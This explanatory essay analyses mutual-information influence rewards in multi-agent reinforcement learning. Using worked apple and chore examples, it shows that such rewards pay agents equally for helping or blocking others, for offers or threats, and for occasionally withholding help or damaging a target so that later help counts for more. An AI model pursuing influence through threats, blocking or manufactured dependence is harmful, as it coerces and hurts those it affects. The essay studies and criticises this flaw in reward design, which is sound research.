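# Why mutual-information influence rewards pay for harm as much as help

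## How an agent is rewarded for influencing another

An influence reward is a bonus that designers give to one learning program for changing what another one does. It is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version that *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still used as a baseline. The bonus grows with how much the other program's behaviour changes. Its formula comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much one uncertain quantity reveals about another.

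### Several learners in one environment

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about the state of an environment and chooses actions that can change it. A reward is a number the agent receives after acting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, putting probability 1 on a single action in each state, or stochastic, spreading the probability over several. Training starts from random policies. At every step all the agents act, their joint action moves the environment to a new state, and each agent gets its own reward and its own, often partial, view of the result. Over many runs, each agent shifts probability towards the actions that bring it more total reward. The agents may share one goal, have opposite goals, as two chess players do, or have goals that partly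 overlap.

Coordination is hard to learn through random exploration. Albrecht and colleagues use a small game in which three robots gather apples, some of which can be collected only when several robots with enough combined skill stand beside them. Each robot has six possible actions, which makes 216 combinations at every step, and robots that act at random rarely find the few that earn a reward. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, make the more general point that successful coordination occupies only a tiny part of the space of joint states and actions, and depends so much on context that a suitable task reward is difficult to specify.

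Rare or late rewards make it even harder to tell which action helped. Yu and colleagues give the example of a pack of predators in which one steps aside so that another can reach a better capture position several moves later. Stepping aside earns nothing at the time. When the team reward arrives, every member gets it, and it doesn't indicate which move helped.

Designers often supplement the task reward with an intrinsic reward, which they compute from the agents' own behaviour or experience. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists several kinds, including curiosity rewards for reaching new states and influence rewards for affecting what teammates do.

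Rewarding influence appealed to Jaques and colleagues partly because it avoided practical problems with some earlier social rewards. Some of these had to be hand-crafted for a single environment, such as a penalty in a foraging game for eating more than a fair share. Others required each agent to see its neighbours' rewards, so that it could be penalised if its own reward strayed too far from the group's. An agent that trains independently may not see those rewards, but it can often see what the others do. Influence is also arguably necessary for coordination, since two agents that carry an object together have to respond closely to each other's movements. But this doesn't show that influence is sufficient for coordination, or what else rewarding it might produce.

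### From an action to a reward

The influencer, k, is the agent that receives the bonus, and the target, j, is the agent whose behaviour determines the bonus. In this example, the target is near an apple, and the influencer can leave the target alone, help it by clearing the path, or block the path. The target then goes for the apple or stays put, with the following invented probabilities.

| Influencer's action | Target goes for the apple | Target stays put |
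|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Help | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Block | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A target that goes for the apple reaches it, which is good for the target. A response table gives the probabilities of the target's actions after each action the influencer could take. Its entries are p(a_j | a_k, s), where a_j is the target's action, a_k is the influencer's action, and s is the state.

At each time step the method of Jaques and colleagues turns the response table into a reward as follows.

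1. The influencer acts, and the target observes the action before choosing its own. Say the influencer helps.
2. The algorithm substitutes the actions that the influencer could have taken instead, here leaving the target alone and blocking it. Everything else about the situation stays fixed, including what the target can see and the memory that its neural network carries over from earlier steps.
3. For each action, the algorithm computes the target's response, which is one row of the table.
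4. It averages the rows, weighting each by the probability that the influencer would take that action in this state. The result is the target's marginal policy.
5. It measures how far the target's response to the action actually taken lies from the marginal policy. This number is the influence reward, c.
6. It adds c to the reward e that the influencer gets from the environment: r = αe + βc.

The weights α and β set how much the task and the influence each count. Jaques and colleagues raised β gradually during training.

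Step 4 in symbols, with b standing for each action open to the influencer in turn, is

p(a_j | s) = Σ_b p(a_j | b, s) · p(b | s).

The sum includes the action the influencer took as well as those it did not take. Jaques and colleagues describe the marginal policy as the target's policy if it did not consider the influencer, but the marginal policy depends on the influencer's own probabilities p(b | s). If an influencer helps half the time and blocks half the time, the target's marginal probability of going for the apple is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. This matches the leave-alone row only by coincidence. If the influencer helped three times in four and blocked otherwise, the marginal probability would be 0.7.

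For step 5 the method needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)].

The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log₂(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x, weighted by p and measured in bits. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains it as the surprise of someone who expects q but observes p. In his example, a player draws from a very large deck of cards and expects the four suits to be equally common, but someone has removed all the black cards. Each red suit then turns up with probability 1/2 instead of the expected 1/4, so the ratio is 2 and the divergence is 1 bit per card. With a full deck, the chance of drawing a hundred red cards in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the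 two distributions are the same. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q generally changes its value.

With the KL divergence in place, the influence reward for one target is

c = D_KL( p(a_j | a_k, s) ‖ p(a_j | s) ),

and with several targets the influencer receives the sum of one such term for each. In the example, the influencer has just helped. The target's response is 0.9 and 0.1, the marginal policy is 0.5 and 0.5, and the reward is

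c = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

If the influencer had blocked, the same two terms would have appeared in the other order and again totaled 0.531 bits. So this influencer averages 0.531 bits per step. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the bonus adds about 0.106 to its reward, roughly a tenth of an apple in a game where an apple is worth 1.

In the basic version of the method, training is centralised, and the algorithm fills in the response table by reading the target's probabilities directly from the target's own network. Influencers and targets form separate groups, and the influencers act first. If both could respond to each other within the same step, the calculation would be circular.

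Jaques and colleagues later dropped both restrictions. They gave each agent a second network that learns, from observed actions, to predict what every other agent will do next. The agent fills in the response table from these predictions, so it doesn't need access to the other agents' policies or rewards. In this version, an agent's action influences what others do at the next time step, so every agent can influence every other. Poor predictions would make the reward noisy, so the agent receives it only when it can see the target.

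### The average reward is mutual information

The reward for a single action has a close tie to an older quantity, which rests on entropy. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is

H(X) = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ p(x),

and it measures how unpredictable X is. A choice between two equally likely options has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has 0.469 bits, and a certain outcome has none. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

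I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

In Chodrow's card example, the suit of a card drawn from a full deck has an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the colour leaves two equally likely suits, which is 1 bit of entropy, so the colour carries 1 bit of information about the suit. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, and X always carries as much information about Y as Y does about X.

Averaging the influence reward over the influencer's actions, each weighted by its probability, gives the mutual information between the two agents' actions. The derivation takes two lines:

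Σ p(a_k | s) · c = Σ p(a_k | s) p(a_j | a_k, s) log₂ [ p(a_j | a_k, s) / p(a_j | s) ]

= Σ p(a_k, a_j | s) log₂ [ p(a_k, a_j | s) / ( p(a_k | s) p(a_j | s) ) ] = I(a_k; a_j | s).

The sum on the left covers the influencer's actions, and the later sums cover the actions of both agents. We get the second line by multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p(a_k | s) and writing p(a_k | s) p(a_j | a_k, s) as the joint probability of the two actions. The last expression is the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the one that would hold if the agents acted independently, which is the mutual information between their actions.

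In the apple example, the target's two options are equally likely before the influencer's action is known, so the entropy of its choice is 1 bit. Once either action is known, one option has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the entropy is 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.531 bits, the same as the KL divergence calculated earlier.

This equality holds on average. Jaques and colleagues reward each action separately so that the influencer can learn which of its actions had the effect, whereas the mutual information is one number for the whole policy. They also note that whether training produces a policy with high mutual information depends on how the learning goes. They hypothesised that agents trained with this reward would learn to coordinate, and they regarded it as a social form of empowerment, an established intrinsic reward for an agent's power over its own future.

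The formula has two properties that bear on whether the hypothesis should hold. First, it contains no term for the target's welfare. Its inputs are all probabilities, from either the response table or the influencer's policy, and the apple's value to the target is not among them. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) describe the reward as one for causal effect on others' actions, whether or not anybody benefits. Yu and colleagues point out that an agent can strongly affect its teammates and still lower the team's return. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent might gain influence non-cooperatively, although influence rewards raised the group's total in their two test games, Cleanup and Harvest.

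The reward also depends on the influencer's own action probabilities, through the marginal policy. With the same target and response table, an influencer that helps half the time and blocks half the time receives 0.531 bits for helping, while one that helps three times in four and blocks otherwise receives 0.168 bits for the same help.

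## Why helping and blocking earn the same reward

The influence reward depends only on the response table and the influencer's own action probabilities. Two situations that share both give the same reward, even if the target does well in one and badly in the other. So replacing a benefit with a harm that shifts the target's behaviour equally leaves the reward unchanged.

### The proof

The proof rests on two facts. One is that KL divergence does not depend on which action carries which probability, as long as both distributions change together. Rename the target's actions in any way, so that a_j becomes σ(a_j), and give each renamed action the probability that the old one had:

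p′(σ(a_j) | b, s) = p(a_j | b, s) for every influencer action b.

The marginal policy is a weighted average of the rows, so if the influencer's own probabilities stay the same, the marginal policy follows the renaming too: p′(σ(a_j) | s) = p(a_j | s). The new reward is

c′ = Σ p(a_j | a_k, s) log₂ [ p(a_j | a_k, s) / p(a_j | s) ] = c,

because the sum contains the same terms as before, in a different order.

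The formula also leaves out the target's payoffs. If we swap "go for the apple" and "stay put" in the response table and keep the apple's value the same, an action that used to send the target to the apple nine times in ten now keeps it away nine times in ten. The action now harms the target instead of helping it, but it earns the same reward.

In the apple example, the exchange turns the help row into the block row and the block row into the help row. If the influencer helps and blocks equally often, the marginal policy is 0.5 and 0.5, which the exchange doesn't alter. Both actions must then earn the same. If an apple is worth 1 to the target, the results are:

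| Influencer's action | Influence reward (bits) | Apples the target can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Help | 0.531 | 0.9 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0.5 |
| Block | 0.531 | 0.1 |

These figures, like the others for the apple example, come from applying the formula to invented probabilities. They are not measurements.

The two rewards differ if the influencer favours one action. In the earlier case, the influencer helps three times in four and otherwise blocks. Blocking earns 1.146 bits and helping earns 0.168, but only because the formula gives rarer actions a larger reward. If the influencer blocked three times in four instead, helping would earn 1.146 bits and blocking would earn 0.168.

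Replacing KL divergence with another common measure leaves the rewards for helping and blocking equal. In *Transport f-Divergences*, Li (2025) lists invariance under one-to-one renaming of outcomes as a property of all f-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence, total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jaques and colleagues tried several measures and, with the basic version of their method, got their best results in Cleanup with Jensen–Shannon, which compares each of two distributions with their average. In the apple example, it gives 0.147 bits for both helping and blocking. The average reward is also the same for both, because mutual information is a difference between two entropies, and entropy depends only on the values of the probabilities, not on which outcomes have them (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2016 notes on information theory).

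Jaques and colleagues conceded that influence can be non-cooperative, and added that whether it leads to cooperation may depend on the environment, the task and the balance between the task reward and the influence reward. The proof supports the stronger claim that the formula itself does not favour cooperation. If influence-rewarded agents do cooperate, the cause must lie in those factors or in how the targets respond.

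### Why leaving the target alone earns least

In the table above, helping and blocking earn the same positive reward, while leaving the target alone earns nothing. A target left alone goes for the apple half the time, which matches the marginal policy exactly, so the divergence is zero.

The result doesn't depend on the influencer's choosing evenly. KL divergence is convex, which means that a blend of two distributions never lies further from a fixed baseline than the two do on average. The leave-alone row (0.5 and 0.5) is an equal blend of the help row and the block row. So for any marginal policy m,

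D_KL(leave alone ‖ m) ≤ ½ D_KL(help ‖ m) + ½ D_KL(block ‖ m).

Leaving the target alone can therefore never earn the highest reward, whatever the influencer's policy. It earns the lowest whenever the target's marginal probability of going for the apple is between about 0.285 and 0.715. Outside that range, the influencer helps or blocks so often that the action it takes most often earns even less than leaving the target alone.

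An influencer that wants the highest average reward should choose its action probabilities to maximise the mutual information. The largest value it can reach this way is the channel capacity, C. The term comes from communications engineering, where the influencer's action would be the signal sent and the target's action the signal received. Nakagawa, Takei and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of the Convergence Speed of the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, state the standard test for whether a set of probabilities achieves capacity. In the notation used here, with m* for the marginal policy that results, the test is

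D_KL( p(a_j | b, s) ‖ m* ) = C for every action b that the influencer uses,

D_KL( p(a_j | b, s) ‖ m* ) ≤ C for every action b that it never uses.

The left-hand side is the influence reward for action b. So under the policy that maximises mutual information, every action the policy uses earns a reward equal to the channel capacity, and no unused action would earn more. *An Improved Lower Bound on Support Size of Capacity-Achieving Inputs* (2026) applies the same condition to a channel whose input can be any number from 0 to 1.

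MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 8* (2010) gives a short proof. The derivative of the mutual information with respect to the probability of action b is the influence reward for b minus log₂ e, a constant of about 1.44. The constant cancels when the influencer moves a little probability from one action to another, leaving only the difference between their rewards. Under the best policy, all actions in use must therefore earn the same reward, because otherwise moving probability to a higher-earning action would raise the average.

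Helping half the time and blocking half the time passes the test. Each action earns 0.531 bits, and leaving the target alone would earn 0. The two actions form a binary symmetric channel, which flips a bit with a fixed probability, here 0.1. *Lecture 8* gives the channel's capacity as 1 − H(0.1), which is 0.531 bits. It also shows that only one marginal policy achieves capacity, in this case the even one. An influencer could keep the marginal policy even while leaving the target alone a fifth of the time, but it would earn nothing on those steps, and its average would fall to 0.425 bits. An even split between helping and blocking is therefore the only policy that reaches 0.531 bits.

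The formula treats inaction like any other action. The best policy drops an action when the response to it is too similar to a blend of the responses to other actions. Nakagawa and colleagues give examples with three inputs and three outputs, in which two of the inputs each produce an output of their own with probability 0.8. If the remaining input produces the three outputs with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3, the best policy never uses it. If the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the best policy uses it about 14% of the time. So if a target left alone usually did some third thing, such as wandering off to explore, leaving it alone could earn a share of the reward.

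Because helping and blocking earn the same bonus, a small difference in effort can determine which one the influencer favors. Suppose the influencer's own apples don't depend on what the target does, and that the effort of helping reduces its reward by 0.05 of an apple, while blocking reduces it by 0.02. Without a bonus, its best policy is to leave the target alone. With an influence weight β of 0.2, its best policy is to block about 54% of the time, help about 46% of the time and never leave the target alone.

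### When harm has more room

In the original table, a target left alone succeeds half the time, so the influencer can raise its chances as far as it can lower them. Many targets are not so evenly placed. Suppose a target left alone already goes for the apple with probability 0.8, while help still raises this to 0.9 and blocking still lowers it to 0.1. An influencer that mixes leaving alone and helping equally gives the target a marginal probability of 0.85, and the mutual information is

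H(0.85) − ½ [H(0.8) + H(0.9)] = 0.610 − 0.595 = 0.014 bits,

where H(0.85) is short for the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.85 and 0.15, and the last figure is rounded from more exact values. If it mixes leaving alone and blocking instead, the marginal probability is 0.45, and the result is

H(0.45) − ½ [H(0.8) + H(0.1)] = 0.993 − 0.595 = 0.397 bits.

Blocking now earns nearly 28 times as much as helping, although the formula is the same for both. The difference comes from the target's starting position, because help can move the target by only 0.1, while blocking can move it by 0.7. If the target starts badly off, helping earns more.

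| Chance that a target left alone goes for the apple | Equal mix of leaving alone and helping | Equal mix of leaving alone and blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.397 bits | 0.014 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.147 bits | 0.147 bits |
| 0.8 | 0.014 bits | 0.397 bits |

Which row applies depends on the environment. In Jaques and colleagues' Box Trapped test, the target starts locked in a box, which resembles the top row. Targets also tend to move down the table as they learn. Another agent can do a lot to help a beginner that rarely finds an apple, but once the target can find apples alone, the other agent can mostly only harm it.

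The imbalance matters most when the influencer has only one way to intervene, or early in training. An influencer that can use all three actions still earns the most by helping half the time and blocking half the time, even when the target succeeds unaided with probability 0.8. Under that policy, helping and blocking again earn 0.531 bits each, and leaving the target alone would earn 0.278. But training starts from random policies, and an influencer that picks the three actions equally often earns 0.794 bits for blocking this target, 0.326 for helping it and 0.132 for leaving it alone. The bonus therefore pushes it mainly towards blocking at first.

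### What a negative value means

One might object that not every version of the reward ignores signs. Jaques and colleagues also tried pointwise mutual information, which compares the influencer's action with the one action that the target then took:

pmi = log₂ [ p(a_j | a_k, s) / p(a_j | s) ].

Unlike KL divergence, this can be negative. It was also their best-performing choice in Harvest for the basic version of the method. For an influencer that helps and blocks equally often, the values are:

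| Influencer | Target | Pointwise value (bits) | Outcome for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Goes for the apple | +0.848 | Good |
| Helps | Stays put | −2.322 | Bad |
| Blocks | Stays put | +0.848 | Bad |
| Blocks | Goes for the apple | −2.322 | Good |

A successful block earns as much as successful help. The pointwise value is negative when the target does something that the influencer's action made less likely than usual, whether that is good or bad for the target. For example, if the target reaches the apple in spite of a block, the influencer loses 2.322 bits because its attempt to do harm failed. Averaged over the target's responses, the pointwise value is again the KL divergence, which is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits whether the influencer helps or blocks.

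### Whether the target's interests enter through its responses

A better objection is that the target's welfare affects the reward indirectly. A target that learns from its own rewards goes for apples because they give it reward, and it reacts to a blocked path because walking into an obstacle wastes effort. If the influencer's action made no difference to what the target should do, a well-trained target would have little reason to respond, and the influencer would earn little. A high influence reward is therefore some evidence that the influencer's action mattered to the target.

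A high influence reward is not evidence that the influencer's action helped the target. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and walking to it reduces the target's reward by 0.2. Going earns the target 0.8 if the path is clear and −0.2 if it is blocked, while staying put earns 0 either way. A well-trained target therefore goes when the path is clear and stays when it is blocked. An influencer that clears the path half the time and blocks it half the time earns 1 bit for either action, even though the target gets 0.8 in one case and nothing in the other.

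The same point holds generally. Let u(a_j, a_k) be the target's payoff when it does a_j after the influencer does a_k. Now add an amount K that depends on the influencer's action alone:

u′(a_j, a_k) = u(a_j, a_k) + K(a_k).

After any given action by the influencer, K changes the value of all the target's options by the same amount. The target's best choice therefore stays the same, and so do the response table and the influence reward, whatever K is. Suppose the target loses 5 apples every time the influencer clears the path, whatever the target does next. Clearing the path is then the worst thing that can happen to the target, but the influencer still earns 1 bit for it. The target's choices reveal how its own options compare with one another, but not whether it would have preferred the influencer to do something else. No formula that uses only the response table and the influencer's probabilities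 can recover that preference.

The argument applies to a single step. Over many steps, a target might learn to avoid an influencer that makes it worse off. The influencer could then lose its bonus in the version of the method that rewards it only for influencing targets it can see. This gives the target some protection, provided that it has somewhere else to go and can tell in time which agents to avoid.

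### What it takes to tell help from harm

Some researchers have criticised information-based rewards for ignoring the size of a change as well as its direction. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) studies single agents that learn a set of different skills without a task reward. The usual way to train such agents maximises the mutual information between skills and the states they lead to. This rewards skills that an observer can tell apart, however small the differences, and the agents often end up with simple, static behaviours. *METRA* replaces KL divergence with a distance based on how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. A similar change to the influence reward would make it depend on how far the influencer moves the target. The reward would still not distinguish help from harm, because moving the target five steps towards the food would count the same as moving it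 five steps away.

To give helping and blocking opposite signs, the measure needs information about what is good for someone. Jaques and colleagues suggested, as future work, that agents could estimate how their actions affect another agent's expected reward, which they described as a form of empathy. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) define such a measure in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. They object that KL divergence doesn't capture how the other agent's behaviour changes, and so has limited use as an incentive to cooperate. Their value influence is the target's expected return given the action the influencer took, minus its expected return averaged over the actions the influencer might have taken. In the apple example, with helping and blocking equally likely, value influence is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 for helping and 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 for blocking.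 The influence reward is 0.531 bits for both.

This measure requires Zhou and colleagues to assume that every agent can observe the full state and everyone's rewards, whereas the influence reward was meant to work without access to other agents' rewards. A signed measure also leaves open whether to reward positive or negative influence. Zhou and colleagues multiply value influence by a running balance of how the other agent has treated the influencer. If the other agent has done more harm than good, the balance is negative, so harming it in return earns a positive reward. They intend this as a deterrent, but their agents, too, earn rewards for harm under some conditions.

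When all the agents share one goal, the team's reward can be used to distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. *PMIC* (2022) reports that strong correlations also appear between agents that collaborate badly, and that simply maximising mutual information can stop them from finding better ways to collaborate. It therefore maximises mutual information for superior joint behaviour and minimises it for inferior behaviour. Yu and colleagues consider this too coarse, because it judges whole runs rather than single actions.

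The paper's own method, MAGIC, measures how far an agent's action changes its teammates' predicted future states. Like KL divergence, this score is never negative. MAGIC multiplies it by a gate between 0 and 1, which is higher when the team's latest step went better than expected. In a predator-and-prey game, removing the gate lowered the final return from 57.6 to 47.3. On three combat maps from the video game StarCraft, it lowered the average win rate from 88.8% to 84.4%, while a standard method with no influence reward won 75.6%. The influence reward therefore still helped on these maps without the gate, perhaps because agents that share a team reward already lose reward when they hinder one another.

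The gate can reduce the reward for a harmful effect to zero, but it can't make the reward negative. It also depends on the whole team's performance at each step, so an agent that gets in a teammate's way can still earn a bonus if the others do well enough at that step.

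## Threats, offers and withheld help

An influencer can change the target's choice with an offer, which makes one option more attractive, or with a threat, which makes the other option less attractive. If the two shift the target's behaviour equally, the influencer receives the same influence reward for either, although the target gains from the offer and loses from the threat.

### A threat and an offer of equal size

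Suppose the target can either do a chore or refuse. Doing it costs the target 2, and refusing costs nothing. A perfect maximiser would always refuse, but most choosers make mistakes, especially when the mistakes are cheap. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a common model of such choices, the logit rule:

p(comply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λd)).

Here d is the target's payoff from complying minus its payoff from refusing, and λ sets how strongly its choices depend on its payoffs. With λ = 1 and d = −2, the target complies 12% of the time.

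Before the target chooses, the influencer can offer it 4 for complying. This raises the payoff from complying to +2, so d becomes 2. Or it can threaten to take 4 away for refusing, which lowers the payoff from refusing to −4, and d is again −2 − (−4) = 2. The target now complies 88% of the time in either case. (Both are visible acts that the target believes, which leaves aside threats sent as messages that it could ignore.)

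If the influencer intervenes half the time, the target's marginal probability of complying is 0.5, and the mutual information is

1 − H(0.119) = 1 − 0.527 = 0.473 bits

for the offer and for the threat. The target's expected payoffs are very different:

- no intervention: 0.119 × (−2) + 0.881 × 0 = −0.24
- offer: 0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × 0 = +1.76
- threat: 0.881 × (−2) + 0.119 × (−4) = −2.24

The offer gives the target payoffs of 2 and 0, and the threat gives it −2 and −4. The threat is the offer with 4 subtracted from both payoffs. Like the amount K earlier, the subtraction doesn't affect behaviour, because the logit rule depends only on the difference between the payoffs. *Homogeneity Bias* lists this among the rule's standard properties. Changing λ changes the rewards for the two interventions, but they remain equal, at 0.028 bits each when λ is 0.2 and 0.870 bits each when λ is 2.

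The threat and the offer earn different rewards if the target's choices depend on the level of its payoffs, not only on the differences between them. Under the Luce ratio rule, an older rule that Goeree and colleagues also describe, the probability of an option is its payoff divided by the sum of all the payoffs. If the target has a fixed income of 10, so that complying is worth 8 and refusing 10, it complies 44% of the time when left alone, 55% under the offer and 57% under the threat. When the intervention is made half the time, the offer earns 0.007 bits and the threat earns 0.012. But the logit rule is probably the closer model of the agents that Jaques and colleagues trained, because their training method reinforces an action according to how much better it turned out than the agent expected.

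### Better or worse than what?

Philosophers who write about coercion also find threats and offers alike in form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, in both cases one party commits to bringing about some consequence if and only if the other acts in a certain way. The difference depends on a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do.

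Some proposals combine an offer with a threat. *Coercive Offers* discusses a test by Steiner, who calls a proposal a "throffer" if complying would leave the recipient above the baseline and refusing would leave it below. In the chore example, the influencer could promise 3 for complying and threaten to take 1 for refusing. The difference between the options is again 2, the reward is again 0.473 bits, and the target's expected payoff is +0.76. Replacing a unit of payment with a unit of penalty lowers the target's expected payoff by exactly 1 and does not change the influence reward.

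Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion shows why the baseline can be hard to choose. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one day to spare him if he performs a task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick uses the baseline the recipient would prefer, so he counts it as a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts another of his cases, in which a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 will now do so only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. The addict prefers the usual arrangement, so this is also a threat, even though the dealer threatens only to withhold the dose.

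Both cases have counterparts in the chore example. In each row below, the influencer makes its proposal half the time and otherwise treats the target as usual.

| Usual treatment | Proposal | Target's expected payoff, usual treatment | Target's expected payoff, proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives 4 for complying | −0.24 | +1.76 |
| Gives 4 whatever the target does | Gives 4 only for complying | +3.76 | +1.76 |
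| Nothing | Takes 4 for refusing | −0.24 | −2.24 |
| Takes 4 whatever the target does | Takes 4 only for refusing | −4.24 | −2.24 |

The target complies 12% of the time under every usual treatment and 88% of the time under every proposal, so each of the four influencers earns 0.473 bits. The first two proposals are identical, but one raises the target's payoff by 2 and the other lowers it by 2.

The last row is a problem even for a measure that has access to the target's payoffs, such as Zhou and colleagues' value influence. The target's average payoff in that row is −3.24, so the proposal scores +1. The measure therefore credits the influencer with helping, even though it regularly hurts the target and only sometimes relents, on a condition.

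### Threats can be cheaper than offers

The offer and the threat earn the same influence reward, but the influencer may lose more by making one than the other. It has to deliver on an offer whenever the target complies, which happens 88% of the time, but has to carry out a threat only in the 12% of cases where the target refuses. *Credible Commitments* notes that threats hurt their maker when they fail to influence the opponent, and Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, observes that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out.

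Suppose that giving the target 4 and taking 4 from it each lower the influencer's reward by 0.5, that the influencer gains nothing from the chore itself, and that the influence weight β is 0.2. An influencer that intervenes half the time gets a bonus of 0.095 per step. Offers lower its reward by an average of 0.220 per step and threats by 0.030. After adding the bonus, it loses 0.126 per step by making offers and gains 0.065 by making threats.

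Some environments favor threats over offers even more. In the Cleanup and Harvest games of Jaques and colleagues, every agent has a fining beam. Firing it lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and lowers the reward of any agent it hits by 50. Neither game has a matching beam for rewarding another agent. Zhou and colleagues note that methods in which agents directly reward or punish one another usually need extra actions for changing other agents' rewards, but these games already have one for punishment. A target that believed it would lose 50 by refusing a chore that would lower its reward by 2 would almost never refuse, so the influencer would almost never have to fire the beam and lose 1.

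The target does have to believe it. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, says that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after bad behaviour minus the probability of punishment after good behaviour. The chore example gives the same result. If the influencer takes 4 with probability p when the target refuses and with probability q when it complies, then

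d = (−2 − 4q) − (−4p) = −2 + 4(p − q).

With p = 1 and q = 0, this is the original threat. If the target expects the influencer to follow through only half the time, d falls to 0, the target complies 50% of the time, and the influencer's reward drops from 0.473 to 0.129 bits. The reward therefore gives the influencer a reason to punish refusals, so that the target keeps believing its threats. Schelling similarly writes that states often communicate their power to hurt by using some of it.

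If p and q are equal, d returns to −2. A target that expects to lose 4 whatever it does will behave like one left alone, so the influencer earns nothing for hurting it. A gift of 4 given whatever the target does also leaves d at −2. The reward therefore favours neither cruelty for its own sake nor unconditional gifts. Schelling says that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly and can only make people act to avoid it. An influencer with this bonus is in much the same position, since it earns something from a harm only if the harm affects a choice.

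### Standing threats and steady help

Under the heading "Conditionality is not unpredictability", Myerson argues that a deterrent works best when opponents know exactly what will trigger punishment, and that erratic punishment only weakens their incentive to behave well. The influence reward is also higher when refusal is clearly linked to punishment, but it is higher still when the threat is sometimes in force and sometimes not.

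If the influencer makes the same threat at every step, the target always responds the same way. That response matches the target's marginal policy exactly, so the reward is zero, as it is whenever the influencer's action never varies. The following figures show the reward approaching zero as the threat becomes more constant.

| Share of steps with an intervention | Average reward (bits) | Target's average payoff, threats | Target's average payoff, offers |
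|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.473 | −1.24 | +0.76 |
| 90% | 0.185 | −2.04 | +1.56 |
| 99% | 0.022 | −2.22 | +1.74 |
| 100% | 0 | −2.24 | +1.76 |

A threatened target is worst off in the row where the influencer's reward is zero. A low influence reward is therefore not evidence that a target is free from coercion. If a target always gives in to a standing threat, there are no punishments to observe and the measured influence is zero. Schelling gives the example of Denmark, which came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, although violence had made the Danes submit.

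The pressure to vary partly relieves a threatened target, because the influencer earns more by dropping the threat on some steps. But the influencer can also make a threat at every step and vary the demand. Suppose it always threatens to take 4, half the time for refusing the chore and half the time for doing it. The target then does the chore 88% of the time under the first threat and 0.2% of the time under the second, and the average reward rises to 0.714 bits.

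A mutual-information reward also harms a target that receives help, because it encourages the influencer to withhold that help some of the time. In the apple example, an influencer that always clears the path gives the target 0.9 apples per step and earns no reward. If it clears the path half the time and otherwise leaves the target alone, it earns 0.147 bits per step, and the target's average falls to 0.7 apples.

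Even an influencer that benefits from the target's success may gain by occasionally withholding help or blocking the target. Starting from steady help, a rare lapse earns the influencer 0.737 bits, or about 0.15 of an apple with β at 0.2, while the target loses 0.4 of an apple. If helping is free, the influencer gains from occasional lapses unless each of the target's apples is worth at least 0.37 of an apple to it. A rare block earns more, 2.54 bits or about half an apple, and the influencer gains from it unless each of the target's apples is worth at least 0.63 of an apple to it.

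The influencer can also increase its reward for helping by making the target need help more. In the earlier figures for different starting positions, lasting damage that cuts the target's unaided success rate from 80% to 20% raises the reward for helping half the time from 0.014 to 0.397 bits.

The philosopher David Zimmerman discussed a human version of this, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An employer offers a destitute person on an island work at a bare living wage, while preventing anyone from building a boat. The wage is better than nothing, so by the usual baseline this is an offer. Zimmerman considers it coercive, because the fair comparison is with what the person could get if the employer did not interfere. Others reply that the employer coerces the person by stopping the boats, not by making the offer. In the apple example, too, the later help is real and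 the harm is the earlier damage. The influencer has a reason to cause that damage because it earns a bonus for each later act of help.

### Blocking that the target does not react to

Threats and offers work by changing what the target chooses, but force can work without changing that choice. Kiener distinguishes volitional coercion, in which people act to avoid a harm, from physical coercion, such as pushing or imprisoning them. Nozick left direct force out of his analysis, and most later philosophers accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the objection that force and threats often go together, as when prisons rely on both walls and penalties for escape attempts.

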